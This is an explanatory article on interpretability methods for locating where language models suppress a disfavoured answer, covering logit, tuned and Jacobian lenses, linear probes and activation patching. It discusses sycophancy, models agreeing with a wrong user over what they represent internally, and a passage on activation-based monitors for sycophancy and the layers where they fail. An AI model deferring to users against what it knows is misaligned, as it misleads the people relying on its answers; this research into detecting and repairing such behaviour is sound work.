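# Where a language model holds back a disfavoured value: gradual suppression through the layers or a gate near the output

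## What it means for a model to hold back a value

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, sometimes refuses to answer a survey question about domestic violence or religious tolerance even while its scores for the possible answers resemble the answers people gave. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern for questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They took it as evidence that safety training blocks answers the model still encodes.

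The same mismatch occurs in simpler tasks. A model may miscount the letters in a word even though its internal activations contain the correct count, or choose a wrong exam answer because the user has just suggested it. Researchers disagree about where in the model the better answer is lost. Some think this happens in the last few steps of the computation, others think it happens over many steps, and others think the answer never gets far enough to need holding back. Following the dispute requires a rough understanding of the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share.

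### From tokens to scores

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding, and then runs this vector through a stack of layers. Models in the GPT-2 family have between 12 and 48 layers, and a typical model with eight billion parameters has 32.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position. The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It is made up of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input and contributes a fixed vector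 in proportion to that response.

Neither block overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. If $h_{l-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of that layer's attention block and MLP, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l .$$

The residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that each of these contributions can be examined on its own. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, traces most techniques for dividing a prediction among a model's parts to this additive structure.

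After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the stream at the final position (it rescales the vector to a standard size) and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row $r_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The result for each token is a raw score, its logit $z_y$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

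$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

Because the stream is a sum, the logit of a token is nearly a sum too:

$$z_y \approx \frac{1}{s}\left( r_y \cdot h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( r_y \cdot a_l + r_y \cdot m_l \right) \right).$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $s$ is the size by which the normalisation divides. (We can fold the normalisation's learned weights into $r_y$.) Because $s$ depends on the whole vector, and hence on every layer, the usual remedy is to treat it as a constant, fixed at its value in the run under study, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) follows this practice, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves normalisation out of the formula. With $s$ fixed, the contributions add up exactly for that run. They don't show exactly what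 would have happened without a given layer, since removing it would have changed both $s$ and the input to every later layer.

Researchers call this accounting direct logit attribution. It measures only direct effects, so a head in layer 10 may have almost no direct effect on the logit of "yes" and still decide the answer by writing something that an MLP in layer 30 uses. Nguyen (2026) notes in *IG-Lens* that the contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities, because the softmax is strongly nonlinear. Contributions can also be negative. Transformer layers ordinarily lower the logits of some tokens, so a negative contribution alone is not a sign that the model is withholding anything.

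### The disfavoured value and the expressed value

A disfavoured value is an answer, opinion, or moral or cultural value that the model demonstrably represents, or gives in another setting, but does not output in the run at hand. The expressed value is what the model outputs instead, whether another answer or a refusal. The term "value" covers both a survey position on divorce and the number 2 as the count of p's in "apple". A disfavoured value may be true, false, admirable or toxic. The definition includes ordinary answers because an experimenter can score them against undisputed facts, such as the number of p's in "apple", whereas the "correct" cultural value has to come from something like a survey average.

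The natural measure of the contest between the two is the logit gap, the score of the disfavoured value minus the score of the expressed one:

$$g = z_d - z_e .$$

Under the softmax formula, the disfavoured value's probability divided by its rival's is $e^g$. The two are equally likely at a gap of zero, and at a gap of −2 the disfavoured value is about one seventh as likely as its rival. The measure works best when each value corresponds to a single token, such as a letter choice or a digit. An opinion that could begin with any of fifty words is much harder to reduce to one $z_d$.

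Suppression occurs when an event inside the model causes the disfavoured value to be less likely to be output than in a matched run without the pressure. The pressure might be a user's stated opinion, a misleading example or a topic that triggers refusal, and the matched run uses the same question without it. The definition requires a causal effect because an internal event could merely correlate with a missing answer. It also requires a matched run to show that the value's chance of being output was lowered and not always low.

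A value can be missing from the output for several other reasons. The simplest is that the model never learned it. Zahraei and colleagues call this representational bias and distinguish it from suppression. On questions of gender equality, for instance, the models they tested mostly answered readily but diverged from the human data. In such cases, there is no suppressed better answer that a clever prompt could bring out.

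Erasure means that the model once represented the value, but later training removed it from the representations, so no prompt, readout or intervention can bring it back. Erasure and ignorance look the same in the finished model, and only a checkpoint saved before that training can show which occurred. Suppression leaves the value in place, so an intervention that releases the missing answer is strong evidence against erasure.

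Outscoring is harder to tell apart from suppression, because softmax probabilities must sum to one, so raising a rival's logit lowers the disfavoured value's probability. Suppose the disfavoured value has a logit of 5 and its rival has 4, which gives the disfavoured value 73% of the probability split between them. If a layer adds 3 to the rival's logit, that share drops to 12% through outscoring, even though the disfavoured value's logit is still 5. Suppression in the proper sense lowers the disfavoured value's own logit, and subtracting 3 from it would produce the same gap of −2 and the same 12% share. A fall in that logit is meaningful only relative to a reference, such as the logits of other answers that neither the question nor the pressure favours, because adding an equal amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

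A value can lose out because the model lowers it directly or because a rival rises, and both happen in real models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and found in each an attention head that directly lowers the logit of a name repeated in the text. The literature review in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a case of a rising rival, in which certain heads in late layers copy the wrong label forward when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples. Many published measurements can't distinguish the two. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied letter counting and used the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct one as a proxy for suppression. They acknowledge that this difference can grow either because the wrong answer's probability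 rises or because the right answer's falls.

Finally, the model may have learned the value but not retrieved it in this run. The information is in the weights, or at an earlier position in the text, but does not reach the position where the model makes its prediction. Part of the letter-counting failure seems to be of this kind. Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the correct count from the activations. For Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy was above 80% at the last token of the word but stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. Some information about the count was therefore missing before any late component could suppress the correct answer.

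### Four accounts of where the value is lost

On the gradual suppression account, many layers, starting well before the end, each lower the disfavoured value a little. This idea draws on the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that every layer of a transformer moves the residual stream a small step towards a better prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found some support for that hypothesis. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in small and medium-sized models, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. If no single middle layer is indispensable for ordinary prediction, perhaps none is indispensable for suppression either. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used ordinary text and put the models under no pressure to withhold anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth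 Is Overridden*, studied a more relevant case, sycophancy, which is the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong. They described the process as a "gradual override" of what the model had learned.

Late gating is the rival account that gets the most attention. It holds that the disfavoured value stays ready for output until the last few layers, where a few components lower it. Zahraei and colleagues describe a gate at the output, installed by safety training, that intercepts an answer already formed. Datta and colleagues point to "negative circuits" made up of the MLPs in the last two layers and, in some models, attention heads in the final layer. The location of certain neurons also supports this account. Lad and colleagues counted neurons whose output weights push particular tokens down and found them most concentrated in the final layers, while neurons that push tokens up peak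 earlier, at around 85% of the way through the model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that run one block of layers several times, both types tend to sit in the closing layers, which run only once, though one model, Ouro, also had them in the repeated block. These findings show that models have the means for late suppression, but counting neurons by their weights can't show whether they act on a disfavoured value or only lower implausible next words.

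On the early redirection account, an earlier signal steers the model to another answer, so the disfavoured value never becomes ready for output and there is nothing to gate. The best-known evidence comes from the same study by Wang and colleagues, which is slightly awkward for the gradual account. When no opinion was present, their readout showed a preference for the correct answer building up in the middle of the network. When the user had stated a wrong opinion, no strong preference for the correct answer ever formed. "Early" here means before the answer forms, which may be halfway through the network. A signal that could steer the model does seem to be available by then. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could detect sycophancy from the first layers onward, with accuracy reaching 99.6% by layer 15 of a Gemma-3 model, though this doesn't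 show that the model uses the signal.

Output bias, which assumes the least of the four, is a constant preference for one response at the final decision, whatever the internal evidence. Datta and colleagues found that their Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly gave "1" as the letter count. On a test set with equal numbers of ones, twos and threes, a model that always answers "1" is right a third of the time. We can explain its errors without supposing that it reacted against the correct count in any particular word.

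The logit sum makes the differences more exact. Let $c_l$ be the contribution of layer $l$ to the logit gap, and compare the pressured run with its matched control:

$$D_l = c_l^{\text{pressured}} - c_l^{\text{matched}} .$$

If the pressure moves the gap from +2 to −4, a drop of 6, then twelve layers that each account for half a logit would fit gradual suppression, while two components near the output that account for 3 each would fit late gating. A constant output bias contributes the same amount to both runs, so it cancels out of $D_l$ and is easy to overlook when only comparing runs. Early redirection also produces negative values of $D_l$ across many layers, because layers that would have built up the disfavoured value no longer do so. The differences alone therefore can't distinguish a layer that pushes the value down from one that fails to push it up. Telling them apart requires inspecting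 the pressured run by itself and then intervening in it.

A model need not fit a single account. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) traced three types of sycophancy through one network. They were most distinct internally at layer 18, but removing the information that distinguished them there had little effect on the output. The same operation had about 80 times the effect at layers 22 to 26, and the output settled only around layers 32 and 33. Someone examining a single layer would have found an early signal at layer 18 or a late commitment at layer 33. Datta and colleagues' evidence suggests that letter counting combines loss on the way to the prediction position, late lowering, and a fixed preference for "1".

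### How late is late

Some of the disagreement is verbal, because papers use "late" for different parts of the second half of the network. Wang and colleagues call the shift towards the user's opinion a late-layer event, but in the 32-layer Llama model that they mainly discuss, it begins around layers 16 to 19, just past the middle. Their causal test replaces activations at layer 32, the last. They chose that layer because they say the runs with and without the opinion differ most there, though elsewhere in the paper they put the peak of the difference near layer 23. Datta and colleagues mean the last two layers when they write of late suppression.

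Raw layer numbers are also a poor way to compare models, because layer 12 is the end of the smallest GPT-2 but only a quarter of the way through the largest. Relative depth corrects for this by dividing the layer number by the number of layers. On this scale, Wang and colleagues' preference shift begins at 0.50 to 0.59 and their intervention is at 1.0. The comparison is still only rough. Lad and colleagues, who plotted many of their results this way, proposed four stages of processing that recur at similar relative depths across models, but they warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

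Where a model holds back a value has practical consequences, including for monitoring. A developer might want a monitor that reads a model's activations and flags agreement that is mere deference to the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the directions in activation space that mark genuine and sycophantic agreement. They were almost parallel in layers 2 to 10 (a cosine similarity of about 0.99), nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07) and partly realigned from layer 30 onward. A monitor that relied on those directions would be useless in the early layers and would work somewhat less well from layer 30 onward than around layer 25.

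Location matters even more for repair. If a few components near the output hold back a value that has already formed, neutralising them should release it, but if the value never formed, the intervention has to come earlier. Even where a late gate exists, intervening there can be risky. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), which aimed to strengthen or weaken basic human values in a model's output, found that interventions in the final layers often made the text less fluent. It also found little value-related information in the early layers. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the study chose layers 11 to 26, a relative depth of about 0.34 to 0.81.

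## What layer-wise readouts show and miss

A transformer produces its scores only after the last layer, so a researcher who wants to know whether a disfavoured value was present at, say, layer 12 has to decode the residual stream there. Different decoding methods often give different results for the same vector. A claim that a value "was still there" at some layer therefore means little unless we know which method the researcher used.

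### The logit lens

The simplest method skips the layers still to come. The researcher takes the stream $h_l$ at the position where the answer will appear, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies by the output matrix $W$ (whose rows are the vectors $r_y$) and applies the softmax:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(h_l)\right).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, for GPT-2. It is still a common starting point, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents it before its successor, the tuned lens.

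Because the stream is a running sum, the lens amounts to setting every later layer's contribution to zero. It shows what the model would output if it stopped at layer $l$. A disfavoured value that ranks first under the logit lens is ready for output, in the sense that the remaining layers only have to leave it alone. The logit gap at layer $l$ follows directly:

$$g_l = (r_d - r_e)\cdot \text{norm}(h_l).$$

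Published versions differ in which alternative they compare against. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts the score of the highest-scoring alternative in the vocabulary. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) compares two specific candidates, such as the colour the context gives an object and the colour usually associated with its name.

The logit lens readout is exact at the last layer but can be badly wrong at earlier ones, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On a sample text, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position.

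The lens also favours some tokens over others. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a body of text, once under the lens and once at the model's output. An unbiased lens could be wrong about individual tokens and still match the model's average. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

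One cause is that the later layers' average contribution across inputs is not zero, but the lens treats it as zero. Another is representational drift. A feature may point in one direction at layer 10 and another at the final layer, and the output matrix fits only the final direction.

Those models are now old, but the bias also appears in newer ones. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested for it in language models that receive images through an adapter, using six photographs of dogs and six of cats. On patches that showed a cat, "dog" still beat "cat" under the logit lens until about layer 45, although there was no dog in the picture. Subtracting these false wins from the correct wins on dog patches left a signal that was weak and unstable before about layer 50. Someone who looked only at the dog photographs could have concluded that the models recognised dogs far earlier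 than they did.

In experiments on held-back values, this bias affects the crossover layer more than the onset layer. A lens biased towards one token shifts the gap curve at that layer in both the pressured run and its matched control. Subtracting one curve from the other removes most of the shift, so the onset layer is fairly reliable. The crossover layer depends on where a single curve passes zero, so the shift can still move it.

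### Why a probability can swing near the end

Probability-based measures, like the one Datta and colleagues used, have a further confound. The distribution over the vocabulary usually becomes more concentrated in layers closer to the output, which can make an answer's probability rise and fall even when nothing has acted on that answer in particular.

Suppose the disfavoured value has a logit of 2, the expressed value has 2.5, and 50,000 other tokens each have 0. Multiplying every logit by the same factor greater than 1 sharpens the distribution but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

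| Factor | Probability of disfavoured value | Probability of expressed value | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.024% | −0.5 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 78.8% | −2.5 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 98.2% | −4.0 |

The disfavoured value trails its rival throughout, but its probability first rises more than four hundredfold and then drops by almost three quarters. It rises early because the 50,000 irrelevant tokens lose probability, and it falls later because the rival's lead grows in proportion to everything else. A plot of its probability by layer would misleadingly look like an answer that formed late and was then pushed down.

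A logit gap restricted to the candidate answers avoids the worst of this problem, because it excludes irrelevant tokens and pure sharpening can't change its sign. Sharpening can still change its size, which grew from −0.5 to −4 in the example. Dividing the gap by the spread of all the logits at the same layer would cancel a pure rescaling. A matched run also helps if it sharpens at about the same rate.

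Raw logits are a poor substitute for either measure. *Steering off Course* (2025) re-examined DoLa, a technique that contrasts readouts from different layers to make answers more truthful. DoLa's reported gains on the TruthfulQA benchmark came partly from treating logit-like scores as log-probabilities. Because these scores were all positive, answers with more tokens got higher totals. The study also raised the benchmark score without comparing layers, by adding a constant to the final logits (20 worked best) and omitting the softmax. Summing logits to compare a short refusal with a long statement of opinion risks the same length bias.

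### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct the logit lens's bias and drift. It inserts a learned affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, before the usual readout:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Each layer $l$ has its own matrix $A_l$ and constant $b_l$. The matrix maps the arrangement of features at that layer to the arrangement at the final layer, and the constant represents what the later layers would have added on average.

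To train the pair, one freezes the model, runs it on ordinary text and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the divergence from the model's own final distribution $p_L$:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_L \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\right)\right].$$

Training the tuned lens starts from the identity map and takes only 250 steps, each on about 262,000 tokens. It needs no labels, which keeps the lens from learning facts that the model lacks. If a value appears under the tuned lens, one fixed map for that layer is enough to turn the residual stream into that answer.

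The correction sharply reduced bias and brought the predictions much closer to the final output, as it was built to do. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on features that the model uses. They found the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's predictions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed them from the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

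A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful for comparing a model before and after safety training, but heavier training could change the representations more, so a reused lens needs checking each time.

The tuned lens has a weakness because it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can learn to forecast the answer from early clues. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its layers numbered from 0 to 100. To answer "red" to one question, the model first had to identify the planet Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward and pushed "Mars" down the ranking.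 In roughly the first third of the network, $A_l$ had almost no effect, and the lens's advantage came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

A tuned lens could distort the dispute over held-back values by making late gating look like early redirection. If the middle layers contain signs that the model will refuse, the lens may translate those signs into a refusal while the suppressed answer is still intact. This effect isn't inevitable. When Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts with wrongly labelled examples, the tuned lens was still more accurate at an intermediate layer than at the final one.

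### Linear probes

A linear probe does without the output matrix altogether. The experimenter collects runs with known labels, such as whether the correct answer is "yes", and fits a weight vector $w_l$ and a constant $k_l$ so that

$$P_l(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_l\cdot h_l + k_l)}}$$

matches the labels on some runs, then tests it on others. For more than two answers, one weight vector per answer and a softmax do the same job. Success shows that the value is decodable, which is the weakest of the three claims. The probe can use any direction in the stream, including one that no later layer responds to.

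What a probe can show depends on its training data. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* fits a new probe at every layer to predict whether the model's answer is correct. If an experimenter also retrains on pressured runs, the probe can learn a new format for the information, so high accuracy only means that the information exists in some form. An experimenter can instead train the probe on control runs, freeze its weights and apply it to pressured runs, which tests whether the information is still in its usual format. The frozen probe's accuracy can fall because the information has gone, or because the pressure has moved it to another direction. In some experiments on sycophancy, accuracy falls below chance, which suggests a reversal more than a loss.

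A successful probe of either type does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that, in tests on pictures of simple objects, the top logits at the final layer carried information about colour, material or size even when the prompt did not mention the attribute. The curves that the tuned lens produces across layers also carried this information. Such information can reach the output without contributing to the answer.

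A probe may also predict the label merely by picking up on the wording of the input. A probe for nationality may do well simply because it has learned which names sound Japanese. A probe for a moral opinion may likewise rely on mentions of religion if most questions with a conservative answer contain them. The experimenter needs a baseline that uses only the words of the question.

### When an answer normally appears

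A layer-wise readout can show an answer being suppressed only after that answer has appeared. A readout at layer 8 may find no trace of the disfavoured value because no answer is ever present that early, with or without pressure. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) measured the depth at which answers usually appear, using 2,256 factual questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. The questions shared a set of 62 possible answers.

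The method is a relative of the linear probe. For each answer $a$ and each layer, Rana averaged the streams of the training questions to which the model had given that answer:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a} h_q .$$

This average is the answer's centroid. A test question counts as readable at that layer if its stream lies closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give, whether or not that answer was correct.

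In all four models, the share of readable questions jumped within a single layer. (Rana calls this the onset layer. It marks the arrival of an answer without any pressure, so it is not the point at which a pressured run separates from its control.)

| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Relative depth | Readable one layer before | Readable at the jump | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
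| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 0.71 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 0.62 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 0.62 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

The figures before the jump are well above the 6–8% obtained with shuffled answers and the 11–18% obtained from the spelling of the question alone. Some information about the answer was therefore decodable early, but the model seemed to make little use of it. Rana took wrongly answered questions and shifted their streams from the centroid of the wrong answer to that of the right one. Before the jump, this corrected 0–1% of the answers. At a relative depth of 0.9, it corrected 83–97%, against 2–4% for random shifts of the same size. Shifts that late are large and close to the output, so they may partly insert the answer directly. The contrast between the early and late shifts is therefore better evidence that decodable information can go unused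 than the late corrections alone.

The centroids also contain information that a logit lens would miss. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rana removed from the stream every direction that the output matrix uses for the tokens of the 62 answers, and readability at a depth of 0.9 stayed at 94%. An answer can therefore disappear from the logit lens and remain decodable, which is a reason not to treat this disappearance as erasure.

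These depths may leave little room for gradual suppression. If answers in the Llama model that Wang and colleagues studied also form at about layer 15, the shift towards the user's opinion starts only one to four layers after the answer would normally form. That would make it hard to distinguish an answer that formed and was immediately suppressed from one that never fully formed. However, the tasks differ, and answers can form at very different depths in models of similar size, as Qwen2.5-7B shows.

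An answer that ranks second from the moment it forms can lose without any later layer suppressing it. Rana also studied near misses, questions that a model answered wrongly in open form but correctly as multiple choice. They made up 52–60% of wrong answers in the three larger models. In near misses, the right answer, which counts here as a disfavoured value, was typically already the closest or second-closest candidate at the jump. For questions that the model also failed as multiple choice, it typically ranked between fourth and eighth.

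It is uncertain how far these depths apply to moral and cultural values. The jump was 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, the only answers in the set that were not names, and 41 to 52 for the others. Survey questions are a further complication because the model often has to answer with a letter. Research that Rana reviews suggests that models first choose an option by its content and then match it to its letter. If so, a logit lens tracking the letter "B" would show nothing in the layers where the model settles on "disagree".

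### The Jacobian lens

The readout that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 is an attempt to detect words that a model could say, whether or not it is about to say them. Its construction starts from a small change to the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$. That change alters the final stream at the same position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, treated as linear. Averaging it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text gives one matrix per layer:

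$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The lens then puts this matrix where the tuned lens has its learned map:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\right).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's answers, $J_l$ comes from measured effects within the model. The lens using $J_l$ predicts the next word worse than either of the other lenses through most of the network. Averaging over many contexts removes effects specific to a single prompt and leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word, now or later in the text.

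The Jacobian lens differs most clearly from the logit lens when the model represents a word that it is not about to output. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. In another test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through "crookedly", the top word in a range of layers was "orange", before the final layers switched to the rest of "crookedly".

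The Jacobian lens found a known unspoken step more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, though only modestly so on two. The tuned lens did worst. Most of the gain was in the middle layers. On the Mars question, the logit lens showed fragments of words below layer 58, while the Jacobian lens already showed "color" and then "Mars". The lenses converge towards the end of the network, so the Jacobian lens adds little to a dispute about the last few layers, but it is more useful for deciding whether a value formed before them.

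The same study divides the network into three regions. Up to about 38% of depth, the Jacobian lens shows little that can be interpreted. From there to about 92%, it shows concepts that persist across several words. Gurnee and colleagues call this band a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which many processes share a small common store. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens it, for general readers, to the few thoughts a person can describe and control. In the remaining "motor" layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. A concept that disappears at 92% of depth may therefore have been suppressed, or it may have been replaced by the next word of the sentence, as "orange" was. Only a matched run in which the model does state the value can distinguish these cases.

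Whether the lens shows a disfavoured value in the workspace doesn't settle what the model is doing with it. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared under the lens whatever the task. Replacing its direction with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines at roughly the right width while no number appeared under the lens, and numbers appeared only when a question required the count. An early trace of a word can even help the model avoid it.

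The Jacobian lens has had little outside testing, and one of the results is discouraging. In the dog-and-cat test, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* found that the lens could distinguish the two animals from the first layer onward in the paper's main example. With Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, it was weak and got worse with depth, and with a 4-billion-parameter model it worked only in the last layers. The logit lens was the better late readout for all three of these models. Although the test used images, it is a reason to validate the Jacobian lens on each model, especially since several experiments on held-back answers use the Qwen family.

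Vocabulary is the larger obstacle to reading values themselves. The lens has one direction for each token, so in one transcript "blackmail" appeared only as "black". An attitude such as qualified support for divorce has no single token. Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to longer words by averaging the streams that precede them, but this version sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

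### What each account predicts

The predictions below assume that each value corresponds to one token, that the readout is at the answer position, and that a matched run without the pressure shows when the disfavoured value normally forms. "Gap" means the logit gap under the logit lens. Even under these assumptions, some rows are hard to tell apart. Gradual suppression that begins as soon as the answer forms looks much like early redirection, and a tuned lens that forecasts the output can make the change look early under any of the accounts. Matching a row does not prove suppression, because that requires activation patching or ablation.

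| Account | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual suppression | Gap begins to rise at the normal depth, then slips below the matched run over many layers | Similar slide, possibly starting earlier | Disfavoured value appears in the middle band and loses rank layer by layer | Frozen probe declines slowly; retrained probe may stay accurate |
| Late gating | Gap follows the matched run until the last few layers, then drops abruptly | Late drop, or an earlier one if the lens forecasts the gate | Disfavoured value ranks high through the middle band and vanishes near the output | Both probes stay accurate until the last few layers; retrained probe may do so to the end |
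| Early redirection | Gap never reaches the level of the matched run; expressed value leads from the depth at which answers form | Expressed value leads early | Disfavoured value stays low; the expressed value or the redirecting cue may appear instead | Frozen probe is weak from the normal depth onward; retrained probe may find traces that the model does not use |
| Output bias | Final gap leans towards the same response in both runs, whatever the question | Favoured response may lead early, in both runs | Correct answer may appear in the middle band, then give way to the favoured response in both runs | Correct answer stays decodable, equally well in both runs |

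## Interventions that separate the accounts

Researchers can't always use layer-wise readouts to distinguish gradual suppression from early redirection, so they also have to change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs. To study held-back values, the researcher first runs the model without the pressure and stores its activations, then runs it with the pressure, and finally repeats the pressured run with one activation replaced by the stored one. If a user's wrong opinion made the model answer B, and a patch at one layer restores the correct answer, D, then the wrong answer depended on something in the replaced activation.

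The recovery score measures how much of the control result the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{pressured}}}{g_{\text{control}} - g_{\text{pressured}}}.$$

Here $g$ is the final logit gap in each run. A score of 0% means the patch did not change the gap, and 100% means it restored the whole control gap. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) use the same score, which they call "normalized logit difference", in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*.

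A probability-based score would be riskier, because a held-back value's probability may already be near zero. Zhang and Nanda ran into this problem with indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, two attention heads lower the right name's logit. Altering the prompt reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, which left almost no room for a further drop, and the probability measure missed one of these heads, while the logit difference detected both.

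Patching also works in reverse, with a pressured activation placed in the control run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Copying control activations into the pressured run shows which of them are sufficient to restore the control behaviour, while the reverse shows which are necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can suppress a value alone, restoring one head's control activation has no effect because the other head still suppresses the value. Putting either head's pressured activation into the control run suppresses the value, which reveals that head's role.

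### An eight-layer example

In a hypothetical eight-layer model, each layer adds 0.5 to the logit gap in the control run, so the gap ends at +4. Under pressure it ends at −2, which could happen in different ways.

| Run | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–7 | Layer 8 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +0.5 each | +0.5 each | +0.5 | +4 |
| Gradual suppression | +0.5 each | −0.5 each | −0.5 | −2 |
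| Late gating | +0.5 each | +0.5 each | −5.5 | −2 |
| Early redirection | +0.5 each | −0.5 each | −0.5 | −2 |

Under gradual suppression, layers 3 to 8 each respond independently to the pressure in the earlier text and subtract 0.5. Under early redirection, layer 2 writes a signal into the residual stream at the answer position, in a direction that the output matrix ignores. Layers 3 to 8 each subtract 0.5 only because that signal is present. The logit lens gives the same curve in both cases, rising to +1 and then falling to −2.

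The next patch replaces the stream at the answer position after layer 4 with the one from the control run, where the gap is +2. Under gradual suppression, layers 5 to 8 still pick up the pressure from the text and subtract a total of 2, so the gap ends at 0. The recovery is (0 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 33%. Under late gating, the patch makes no difference, because the pressured run also had a gap of +2 at that point. Layer 8 still subtracts 5.5, the gap ends at −2, and the recovery is 0%. Under early redirection, the patch removes the signal, so layers 5 to 8 add 0.5 each, as in the control run. The gap ends at +4, and the recovery is 100%.

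Repeating the patch after every layer gives each account its own profile.

| Patch after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual suppression | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Late gating | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Early redirection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

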